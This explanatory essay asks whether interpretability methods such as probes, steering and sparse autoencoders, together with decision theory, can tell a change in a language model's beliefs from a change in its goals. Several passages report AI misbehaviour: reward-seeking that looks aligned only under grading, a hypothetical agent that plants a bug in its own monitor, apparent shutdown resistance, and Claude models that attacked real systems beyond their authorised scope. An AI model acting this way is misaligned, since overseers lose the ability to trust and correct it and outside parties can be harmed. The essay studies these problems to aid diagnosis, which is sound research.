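# Can interpretability tell a change in a model's goals from a change in its beliefs?

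## What it means for a model's beliefs or its goals to change

Interpretability is the study of what the patterns of numbers inside an AI model represent and how they lead to the model's output. Researchers hope to use it to find out what training has done to a model. Further training can change what a model takes to be true, what it aims at, or both, and its answers may look the same in each case. People explain one another's actions by pairing a belief with a desire, usually without much trouble. It is far less settled how to do this for a language model, a network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word.

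### One recommendation, four explanations

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant built on a language model, and the developer trains the model further. Before this training, the assistant suggested several blenders about equally often. Afterwards, it nearly always suggests one particular blender. The training may have led the assistant to believe that this blender is reliable, or given it the aim of selling the blender. The assistant may have come to believe that its grader, the person or program that scores its answers during training, rewards recommending the blender. Or it may have picked up a habit of naming the blender whenever a customer mentions smoothies.

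A customer who asks for a blender gets the same answer every time. The differences and the consequences of a wrong diagnosis appear in other situations.

| What the update changed | Conduct to expect elsewhere | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the blender is reliable | The assistant expects few returns and advises against an extended warranty; a record of burnt-out motors changes its advice | Correct the product information or the training texts |
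| Aim of selling the blender | The assistant plays down bad reviews and looks for a new argument when one fails | Remove whatever in training favoured the sale |
| Belief that the grader rewards recommending it | The assistant switches products once it believes the grader prefers another | Weaken the pursuit of the grader's approval itself |
| Habit that follows a cue | The name turns up wherever the cue does, even in a poem about smoothies | Find the examples that taught the pairing and train against them |

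The repair for the grader case is the easiest to get wrong. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader rewards, whether or not users or developers want that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that such a model and a well-intentioned one can look identical while being graded. Training against bad conduct may then update only the model's beliefs about what earns reward. In the shop example, penalising the recommendation would stop it, but the assistant would still seek approval.

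Developers already face this kind of diagnosis. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or confused, and the two call for very different fixes. Confusion is a real possibility. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a model appeared to resist being shut down, but stopped doing so once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

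In 2026, Anthropic revised its explanation of why its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic at first blamed a false belief, since the models kept writing that the targets were simulated. It then reran one of them, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the record with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It attacked significantly less often when Anthropic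 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its behaviour evidently depended partly on its belief about permission.

### Belief, goal and habit

In the working definitions used here, a *belief* is a state that represents how things are and that the model uses across many tasks, whatever it is aiming at. A *goal* is a state that makes the model favour some outcomes over others and choose actions it expects to bring them about. A *habit* is a trained response to a cue, and it does not depend on what the model expects to happen. These definitions do not require a conscious mind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

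There is some evidence that the definition of belief fits real models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models cases with an uncertain yes-or-no answer, drawn from kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and social science experiments. They presented each case in 16 ways. In some prompts they asked for a probability, and in others they offered a bet at given odds or asked for a decision under stated stakes, such as a missed case counting twice as much as a false alarm. They estimated one hidden number per case, the model's degree of belief, from the answers to some prompts and used it to predict the remaining answers.

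For highly capable models, these predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two numbers for the hidden state instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much harder to predict. A single number kept predicting the answers even as the stakes changed from prompt to prompt, which comes close to meeting the "whatever it is aiming at" condition. Because the method uses only the models' outputs, it supports attributing beliefs to them in these settings but does not locate any belief inside the network.

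A belief and a goal can have the same content. Chalmers gives the example of one system that believes lenders often deny loans to members of some group, and another that has this as its goal. Likewise, "customers buy this blender" could be something the shopping assistant believes or an outcome it works towards. Beliefs and goals differ in the role they play. Roughly, a system has an outcome as its goal when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true.

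A model pursues a *terminal* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal because it believes that doing so serves another goal. Suppose the assistant promotes the blender only because it believes that blender sales help the shop. If it learns that the shop loses money on each one, it will stop promoting the blender but still have the goal of helping the shop. A change in belief can thus create or remove an instrumental goal, and an observer who reports only that "the goal changed" has missed the cause. Reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues define it, can be either kind of goal. A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or want it as protection against being modified.

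A habit can look like a belief or a goal. Højmark and colleagues mention a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. This raises its score, so it looks like a strategy for getting reward, but the model may do it without representing the grader.

Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) observe in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that many different combinations of the two could then explain the model's behavior. This is why researchers are interested in examining its internals.

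### Weights, activations and lasting states

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new list from the old one, and the last list gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The *weights* are the numbers that determine these computations. A large model has billions of them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. An *activation* is the list computed at one layer for one piece of text. Activations exist only while the model runs. Researchers usually take them from the *residual stream*, the representation that passes from layer to layer.

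This division matches one that philosophers make between lasting and active states. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a lasting state, while a judgement someone is making right now is an active one. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the lasting states and the activations would encode the active ones. The updated assistant can therefore hold a belief about the blender while it helps a customer choose socks, and the belief becomes active only when blenders come up.

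A researcher who reads activations sees what the test prompts bring up, and may miss a changed belief because no prompt touched it. It is also possible to find a change where none has lasted. A customer who pastes in a glowing review may give the assistant an active belief that disappears with the conversation and leaves the weights alone. (Whether such states belong to the model or to the character it is playing is a further complication.)

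### How training changes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of data or rewards. In its supervised form, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In *training on human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its predictions serve as scores. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from any source.

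None of these procedures specifies which kind of internal state should change. Rewarding a model for recommending the blender makes the recommendation more likely, and a new belief, a new goal or a new habit would each have that effect.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's habit to a reward used in training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The reward applied only to samples with the Nerdy instructions, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Nothing in the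 episode suggests that the model expected goblins to achieve anything, so "habit" seems the right word. This habit was easier to notice because it involved a rare word that is easy to count, whereas a bias towards one blender could spread in the same way and be much harder to detect.

*Continual learning* is repeated updating of a model after its first release, through its weights or a stored memory. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model. Some retrain the weights, and others rewrite only the model's instructions or a running playbook that it reads before each task. One test, which concerns belief directly, required the methods to teach the model facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without disturbing facts that had stayed the same. Detecting an update depends on where it is stored. If the shop's assistant keeps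 the advice about the blender in its notes, comparing the weights before and after won't reveal the change.

### Reading and altering activations

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict a label, such as true or false:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The logistic function turns this score into a probability, here about 0.69. Real activations have thousands of entries. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) fits probes of this form at every layer of a model to estimate the probability of a hazard.

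In the blender example, a researcher could record activations while the model reads true and false statements about appliances, adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups, and test the probe on statements not used to fit it. If the score for "this blender is reliable" rises after the update, that is evidence of a changed belief, but not proof, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

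Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which probes could read the colour of the piece on a given square. When researchers changed the activation to represent the other colour, the network's moves became more appropriate to the altered board.

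*Steering* is an intervention of this kind. It adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

x becomes x + c·v

The list v is the direction, and the number c sets how far the activation moves and which way. The weights stay fixed, and the remaining layers process the altered activation, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over one group of examples and subtract the average over another. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this method and includes a run with c set to zero, to catch any differences caused by the set-up rather than by adding v. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), the direction represents a model's inclination to call an outside tool, measured before the model has written any reasoning. Adding the direction is meant to strengthen that inclination, and subtracting the direction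 is meant to suppress it.

The choice of examples matters more than the arithmetic for telling beliefs from goals. Suppose a researcher builds v by contrasting answers that recommend the blender with answers that recommend its rivals. That direction combines everything that differs between the two groups, so pushing along it could raise recommendations whether they came from a belief, an aim or a habit. A direction built from descriptions of reliable and unreliable appliances, with no sale involved, would be more informative. If pushing towards "unreliable" makes the model recommend the blender less often, a belief about reliability is probably involved. A push that has no effect is weaker evidence, because *Interpretability without actionability* reports near-perfect internal representations in a model whose errors such methods still could not correct.

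Probes and steering both start from a contrast the researcher has chosen, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* is trained on the activations alone. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and reconstructs the activation from that list. Each entry corresponds to a direction in activation space, and a direction that responds to one recognisable thing is called a *feature*. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Chalmers discusses, the largest autoencoder had 34 million entries, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

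A feature usually corresponds to a concept, which is only part of a belief or a goal. Features for "blender" and "reliable" might both be active whether the assistant believes the blender is reliable, believes it is unreliable, or is just reading a customer's question about it.

### What a detector would have to report

In a 1974 work on how to interpret a person from scratch, the philosopher David Lewis proposed recording each attitude (belief or desire) with its degree, the time, and the proposition it concerns. This format also suits AI models, and Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to build systems that keep such a log for a model. Researchers would then diagnose an update by comparing the entries from before and after it.

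The comparison has to show that something changed by more than an unrelated update would have changed it, since almost any training shifts many activations a little. It has to identify whether the change was in a belief, a goal, both, or neither, as when the model has only acquired a habit. It also has to specify what the change was. For the assistant that now trusts the blender, a full report might put the assistant's degree of belief that the blender is reliable at 0.5 before the update and 0.9 after it, with no change in its beliefs about its grader or in its goal of finding the customer a suitable appliance. The unchanged entries matter as much as the changed one, because the same update could change both a belief and a goal.

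A belief about the blender's reliability differs in content from a belief about the grader's tastes. "A belief changed" would be a correct report in both cases, but a developer who knew only that might spend weeks correcting product data for an assistant that was trying to please its grader. Identifying goals is harder still. In early 2025, Chalmers judged that probing works for belief-like states, but saw no obvious way to extend it to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

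## Why the same behaviour fits different beliefs and goals

Suppose the blender assistant cares about sales that last. The customer keeps the blender if it is reliable and otherwise returns it, which makes the sale worth nothing. Before the update, the assistant gives the blender a 0.4 probability of being reliable and puts a value of 10 on a lasting sale, so the expected value of recommending it is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Recommending a rival product is worth 5 whether or not the blender is reliable, so the assistant recommends the rival.

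After the update, the assistant recommends the blender. The probability it assigns to a lasting sale may have risen to 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. Or the probability may have stayed at 0.4 while the value of a lasting sale rose to 15, which gives 0.4 × 15 = 6. Improving the rival doesn't distinguish the two cases, because either assistant will keep recommending the blender until the rival is worth more than 6. The two assistants would choose differently on some other tasks, but it is possible to offset differences in probability with differences in value so completely that two assistants make the same choice every time.

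### Trading probability against value

Decision theory describes a choice in terms of *acts* and *states*, the ways things might be. Write p(s) for the agent's probability that state s holds, and u(a, s) for the value of what act a leads to in that state. The expected value of an act is the sum of p(s)·u(a, s) over all the states. Now pick any positive number c(s) for each state and define a second agent:

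p′(s) = p(s)·c(s) / Z

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) / c(s)

Here Z is the sum of p(s)·c(s) over all the states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The two c(s) factors cancel in each product p′(s)·u′(a, s), so every act's expected value for the second agent is its expected value for the first agent divided by Z. Dividing every value by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the two agents make the same choices from every menu.

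For the assistant before its update, let c be 1.5 if the blender is reliable and 2/3 if it isn't. Multiplying the probabilities by c raises the probability of "reliable" from 0.4 to 0.6. Dividing the values by c makes recommending the blender worth 10/1.5, or about 6.67, if it is reliable. Recommending the rival is then worth about 3.33 if the blender is reliable and 7.5 if it isn't. The expected values are still 4 for recommending the blender and 5 for recommending the rival, so an assistant that thinks the blender is probably reliable can behave the same as one that thinks it probably isn't.

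New evidence doesn't help tell the two assistants apart either. Bayes's rule multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the evidence given that state, which leaves the factor c(s) unchanged. So if both assistants read the same record of burnt-out motors, their choices still match.

This trick requires the value of an outcome to depend on the state in which it occurs, which economists call *state-dependent utility*. This is common in ordinary life. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain. In classic work from 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane studied the trouble it causes for anyone who infers probabilities from choices. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks the blender is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and bets in store credit. If the blender is unreliable, refunds will drain the shop and credit will buy half as much. The shopkeeper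 is then indifferent between one unit of credit if the blender is reliable and two units if it isn't. An observer who assumes that credit always has the same value will conclude that the shopkeeper's probability for "reliable" is 2/3.

One way to separate beliefs from goals is to ask about a second kind of preference. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds preferences over lotteries that fix the chance of a state and a prize together, such as an even chance that the blender is unreliable and the shopkeeper holds one unit of credit. Because the lottery stipulates the chances, the shopkeeper's beliefs don't affect the answers, which reveal only how the value of credit varies with the blender's reliability. Combined with ordinary choices, the answers determine a unique probability distribution, at least over states in which the shopkeeper cares which prize they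 get. But nobody can hand out a state of the world as a prize, so these preferences have to come from answers to hypothetical questions, and a model's answers may not match what drives its behaviour.

### What a complete record of preferences settles

Several *representation theorems* in decision theory show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected value for some probabilities and utilities. The theorems differ in how precisely they determine those probabilities and utilities.

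Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem yields a single probability function, and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. To get this result, it assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state, so c(s) must be constant. It also requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including "constant acts", which have the same consequence in every state. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that no real agent meets this condition. For example, someone who thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity would need a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lives on for 200,000 years. A later version of the theorem needs only two constant acts but has the same problem.

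Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, asks for less. The agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true, and each proposition has both a probability and a utility. The weaker demands leave more open. Set the utility of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0, and choose a number k small enough to keep 1 + k·u(X) positive for every proposition X. Then the following pair fits the same preferences:

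p′(X) = p(X)·(1 + k·u(X))

u′(X) = u(X) / (1 + k·u(X))

Only the product of probability and utility stays fixed. Suppose X has probability 0.4 and utility 1, and Y has probability 0.5 and utility 0.2. With k = 0.5, X's probability becomes 0.6 and Y's becomes 0.55. The agent now considers X more likely than Y, though its preferences haven't changed. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* gives the example of Karla, who hopes for a successful career. We can't tell from her preferences whether she thinks "snow in London and a successful career" is more or less likely than "snow in Copenhagen and a successful career".

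The ambiguity disappears if Karla's utilities have no upper or lower limit, which is hard to believe of anyone. Richard Bradley removes it by adding preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine". No ordinary choice between meals reveals such a preference. James Joyce adds a separate ranking of propositions by how confident the agent is in them. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* rejects Joyce's remedy for an interpreter who has only behaviour to go on, since behaviour doesn't supply the ranking. This objection is weaker for a neural network, where a researcher might get the ranking by reading activations.

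The two descriptions of Karla may be different notations for the same facts. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared this kind of indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade. *Realism and representations in decision theory* accepts that some pairs of representations are equivalent in this way, but argues that representations can yield the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The blender example supports that argument, because a developer who believes the assistant's probability is 0.6 will look for the source of a false belief, while one who believes it is 0.4 will look for something odd in its values.

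The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* offer another reply: inference to the best explanation favours treating the probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem as the real causes of an agent's preferences. People usually reason about each other this way, and the inference may well be right for an agent whose choices closely follow Savage's axioms. But it depends on a standard for what makes one explanation better than another.

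### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Simplicity, the obvious standard, fails in a setting that *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) analyses. The setting is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards an agent seeks from its behaviour. The observer already knows the agent's *policy*, the action it takes in every situation, so watching for longer adds nothing. The observer has to split the policy into a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* P, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its errors. A pair is compatible with the policy π when P(R) = π.

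Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function whatever is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line. Let P be a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Three of the resulting explanations are especially crude:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and simply names the blender |
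| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | It hates doing what it does and always picks what it hates |

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward produces π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each pair in the table consists of π plus a few lines of code, so its complexity is close to the minimum. Preferring simplicity also doesn't rule out a pair with the opposite reward. If (P, R) fits the policy, then so does a pair that reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back,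 which adds almost no length. An assistant that competently seeks good blenders for its customers is about as simple as one that seeks bad ones and gets every decision backwards.

The explanation a sensible person would give is probably more complex than any of these, because it has to specify exactly how the agent goes wrong. In one experiment on human bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such facts. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex is a conjecture with qualitative support, and the theorems about the crude pairs assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Measuring simplicity by running time as well as program length still doesn't single out the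 sensible explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who interpret each other successfully must share *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or an ordinary mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. A developer who compares two versions of an assistant needs them too. Assuming that both versions act sensibly on their beliefs rules out most of the crude explanations, but different combinations of probability and value can still explain the same behaviour.

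### Assumptions that restore an answer

Knowing the goals helps a great deal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent reveals how its environment works. Their agent receives a goal as part of its input. The goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. They assume that the agent's chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, they can recover it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

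√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.4, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10. The method gives the agent either-or goals. A maintenance robot told to either repair a machine or alert an engineer will choose whichever it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

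Richens and colleagues note that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem adds the remaining case, deriving a world model from a policy and a goal, so any two of the three give the third. A developer who sees only the assistant's changed recommendations has information about the policy alone. Even with two of the three, recovering the world model requires seeing the policy across many goals, and recovering the reward requires seeing it across many environments. When an agent aims only at the immediate result of its next action, its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities in its world model, even if the policy is optimal.

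The theorem recovers the true probabilities, assuming the agent is competent. For a mistaken assistant, we need a variant that assumes the agent performs nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The method then recovers that model, including its errors. The original proof also covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds the qualification that an agent may need an accurate model only of the steps that determine whether its tasks succeed. An assistant could therefore know a lot about returns without knowing how blenders are made.

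Competence in one environment is not enough to identify an AI's beliefs, even when the observer knows its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments, where blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two internal models that agree exactly on how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. Patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. On the first model, treatment 1 now succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time. On the second, treatment 1 succeeds 40% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80% of the time. An AI with the first model will therefore give everyone treatment 1, while an AI with the second will give everyone treatment 0. An observer can't tell from the earlier data which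 model the AI has. In other cases, Bellot and colleagues can use earlier behaviour to rule out some decisions in advance.

### From behaviour to mechanism

An appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann shows how looking inside an agent can help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below 0.5. Both programs call on this hand, but anyone who can read the code can tell which version of Alice wants the money. This works only if the variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the values inside a neural network don't come with names.

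Long before language models, philosophers disagreed about the value of inside evidence for *radical interpretation*, the task of interpreting a person from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter only evidence of behaviour. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the state of each part of his body and how those parts affect one another. Lewis then listed principles to connect these facts with Karl's mind. The two that matter most here are that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that they should be roughly those we would have had with his evidence and training.

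The second principle, which Lewis calls charity, could help choose between some of the combinations of beliefs and goals above that fit the behaviour equally well. It works fairly well for a model's beliefs, since the developer has the training data and can ask what a reasonable learner would conclude from it. It is risky for goals because it presumes that the model's basic values resemble ours, which is often what is in doubt.

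Lewis didn't think that two quite different interpretations of Karl could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he wrote, "we have not yet found all the constraints". *Radical interpretation and decision theory* expresses doubt that decision theory will supply the missing ones. Researchers could also look for them inside neural networks. As Chalmers points out, Lewis's task was never practical for human beings, but researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of what an AI system computes. They can ask what an internal state carries information about and what the system uses it for.

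### A network that stores only action values

Examining a network's internals helps tell a change in goals from a change in beliefs only if the network represents the two separately. Some game-playing agents learn an *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the total reward they expect if they take action a in situation s and then act as usual. After each attempt, training moves this value towards the reward that followed.

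If the shop's assistant worked like this, it would store a value of 4 for recommending the blender before the update and 6 afterwards. A researcher could read the 6 perfectly and still not know whether more customers had kept their blenders or the trainer had raised the reward for a lasting sale. Either change would raise both the average reward and the stored value from 4 to 6, so the assistant's weights would be ambiguous in the same way as its behaviour.

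In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed an alternative, the *successor representation*. In a common modern form, the agent learns two lists. One, written ψ(s, a), holds how much of each kind of outcome the agent expects to follow from an action, with later outcomes counting for less. The other, w, holds the reward for one unit of each outcome. Combining the two lists in the way a linear probe combines its weights with an activation gives the action value:

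Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

Suppose the outcomes are "lasting sale" and "return", and the assistant starts with ψ = (0.4, 0.6) and w = (10, 0), so Q is 4. If it starts to trust the blender, ψ becomes (0.6, 0.4) and w stays the same. If it starts to value the sale more, w becomes (15, 0) and ψ stays the same. Q is 6 in both cases, but a researcher can now see which list changed.

The separation isn't perfect. What follows from an action depends partly on what the agent does next, so a new goal can alter ψ by changing the agent's later actions. For example, an assistant that values the sale more may talk customers out of returning the blender, which makes a lasting sale more likely. The result also depends on which outcomes the lists contain. Suppose the assistant values a lasting sale at 10 only because it believes that each one brings the shop 2 units of profit, and it values each unit at 5. If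 it learns that the profit is 3, the value of a sale rises to 15. This is a change in belief, and the assistant's terminal goal hasn't changed, but it looks like a new goal if the lists contain sales instead of profit.

The earlier trade also appears here. Any reversible mixing of the entries of ψ, undone by the opposite mixing of w, leaves every action value unchanged, so a researcher can't tell from the numbers alone which entry stands for lasting sales. This is less of a problem for diagnosing an update, because if the same mixing applies before and after, a change confined to one list still appears only in that list. A researcher may therefore be able to tell whether training altered ψ or w without knowing the exact probabilities or values. Showing that ψ functions as a belief and w as a goal requires further evidence.

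### Reuse across tasks

That evidence can come from how the network uses each state. Beliefs about the world are useful for many goals, so if a state represents the blender's reliability, the model should draw on it for many purposes, including some unrelated to selling. If a state makes the model want the sale, it should affect choices even when reliability is not in question, since a goal applies whatever the model believes. The results of Richens and colleagues give this *reuse criterion* some theoretical support, because they show that an agent competent across many goals must encode how its environment works. They add that encoding this information doesn't prove that the agent plans with it.

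Two further tasks distinguish the assistant that trusts the blender from the one that wants to sell it. In the first, the shop asks for the expected cost of a warranty that pays £50 if the blender proves unreliable. The estimate depends on the assistant's belief about reliability but not on its wish to sell. In the second, a customer has tested the blender thoroughly and will certainly keep it once bought, but wants a concession. The assistant must decide how much to give up for the sale, measured on the same scale as its other values.

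| | Before the update | Belief changed | Goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the blender is reliable | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value of a lasting sale | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Expected value of recommending it | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected warranty cost | £30 | £20 | £30 |
| Largest concession for a certain sale | 10 | 10 | 15 |

This test can mislead if it relies on behaviour alone, because an assistant whose goal is to make the sale might quote a low warranty cost to win the customer over, which would look like a change of belief. A researcher with access to the model's internals can directly alter the internal state suspected of representing reliability, and check whether the recommendation and the warranty estimate both change while the concession stays the same. Researchers have tried experiments of this kind on language models, although it is disputed whether such models have states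 that fit the description. If the recommendation is only a habit, changing the reliability state or the value of the sale should not affect it.

A model can reuse an estimate to different degrees. A network trained separately on sales and warranties could store two estimates of the blender's reliability. If an update raised only the sales estimate, the assistant would recommend the blender as though it were reliable but price the warranty as though it weren't. Neither estimate would be a belief in the full sense, since the model wouldn't use it across many tasks. Correcting the product information might also fix only one estimate, so a developer would have to retest both tasks.

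## Where the line between belief and goal falls in a language model

The warranty and concession tests assume that the shop's assistant has one internal state that represents the blender's reliability and another that makes it want the sale. Developers don't build such states into a language model, so any states that function as beliefs or desires have to emerge during training. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any do and, if so, what those states would belong to.

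### Content and attitude

Chalmers uses the term *propositional interpretability* for explaining an AI system through its *propositional attitudes*. Each attitude combines a content with a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it or merely supposing it. If a customer asks whether the warranty covers a burnt-out motor, the assistant has to suppose while answering that the motor burns out, without believing or wanting it.

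Philosophers who ask what an internal state represents look mainly at its causes and its effects, which Chalmers calls *information* and *use*. On the information principle, a state represents burnt-out motors if it tends to occur when motors have burnt out. On the use principle, it represents them if it drives the processing and behaviour appropriate to burnt-out motors. Probes rely on information, and interventions test use. In one experiment Chalmers describes, researchers edited a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Because the model used the new fact in only some tasks, it had at most part of a belief.

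The information principle works poorly for goals. A state that represents a burnt-out motor should occur when a motor has burnt out, but the assistant wants a lasting sale before any sale has happened, and may keep wanting one even if none ever does. Probes for goals are also hard to fit, because a researcher would already need to know the model's goals to label examples as "wanted" or "not wanted". The use principle is more promising, because goals affect what a system does. But beliefs affect this too, so the trade between probability and value is still a problem.

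### Uncertain drives and shifting beliefs

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which knowing any two helps an observer guess the third. Observers can usually guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, but nobody has a comparable list for language models. The first stage of training rewards a model for reducing prediction error, but that may not be what the model wants, just as animals don't think about spreading their genes even though evolution rewarded them for it.

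People's actions help reveal their beliefs. If a shopkeeper praises one blender but uses another at home, we treat the choice at home as better evidence of what the shopkeeper believes. A model that only converses doesn't provide this separate evidence, because its statements are its only actions. If it praises the blender to one customer and criticises it to the next, neither statement is obviously the one that reveals what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggest studying models that operate software, because they have more opportunities to act in ways that contradict what they say.

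Prompts can also change the belief that a researcher is trying to measure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different AI model. A test for lying would count "I am Qwen" as a lie, because Gemini gives its real name in other conversations. But they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim without convincing evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. In other tests, Gemini played characters such as a secret service agent guarding a bunker, and telling it "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always brought back its usual identity.

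They conclude that the first prompt seems to have changed what the model took itself to be. If Gemini had only been obeying instructions, "pretend to be Qwen" should have worked equally well, but it didn't. The evidence is still what the model said, and the dispute is about whether to take that at face value. For a developer, this means that asking the assistant a question before and after an update may itself shift the belief the question is meant to measure.

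### Supplying the goal

Smolin and Wilder avoid the uncertainty about drives by telling the model what to aim for. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas, with 16 prompts per case. Twelve of the prompts formed four sets of three. Within each set, one prompt described the stakes as a probability threshold, another described the same stakes as the relative severity of two errors, and the third described them as a bet.

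Suppose a bet earns r points if a patient has kidney disease and loses one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when p·r > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(r + 1). For r = 2, the threshold is one third. In the matching prompts, the model was told either to screen the patient if the probability was at least 33.3%, or that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. A model that accepts the stated stakes should give the same answer to all three versions.

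Smolin and Wilder used a simple formula to connect the model's hidden degree of belief, z, with its decisions:

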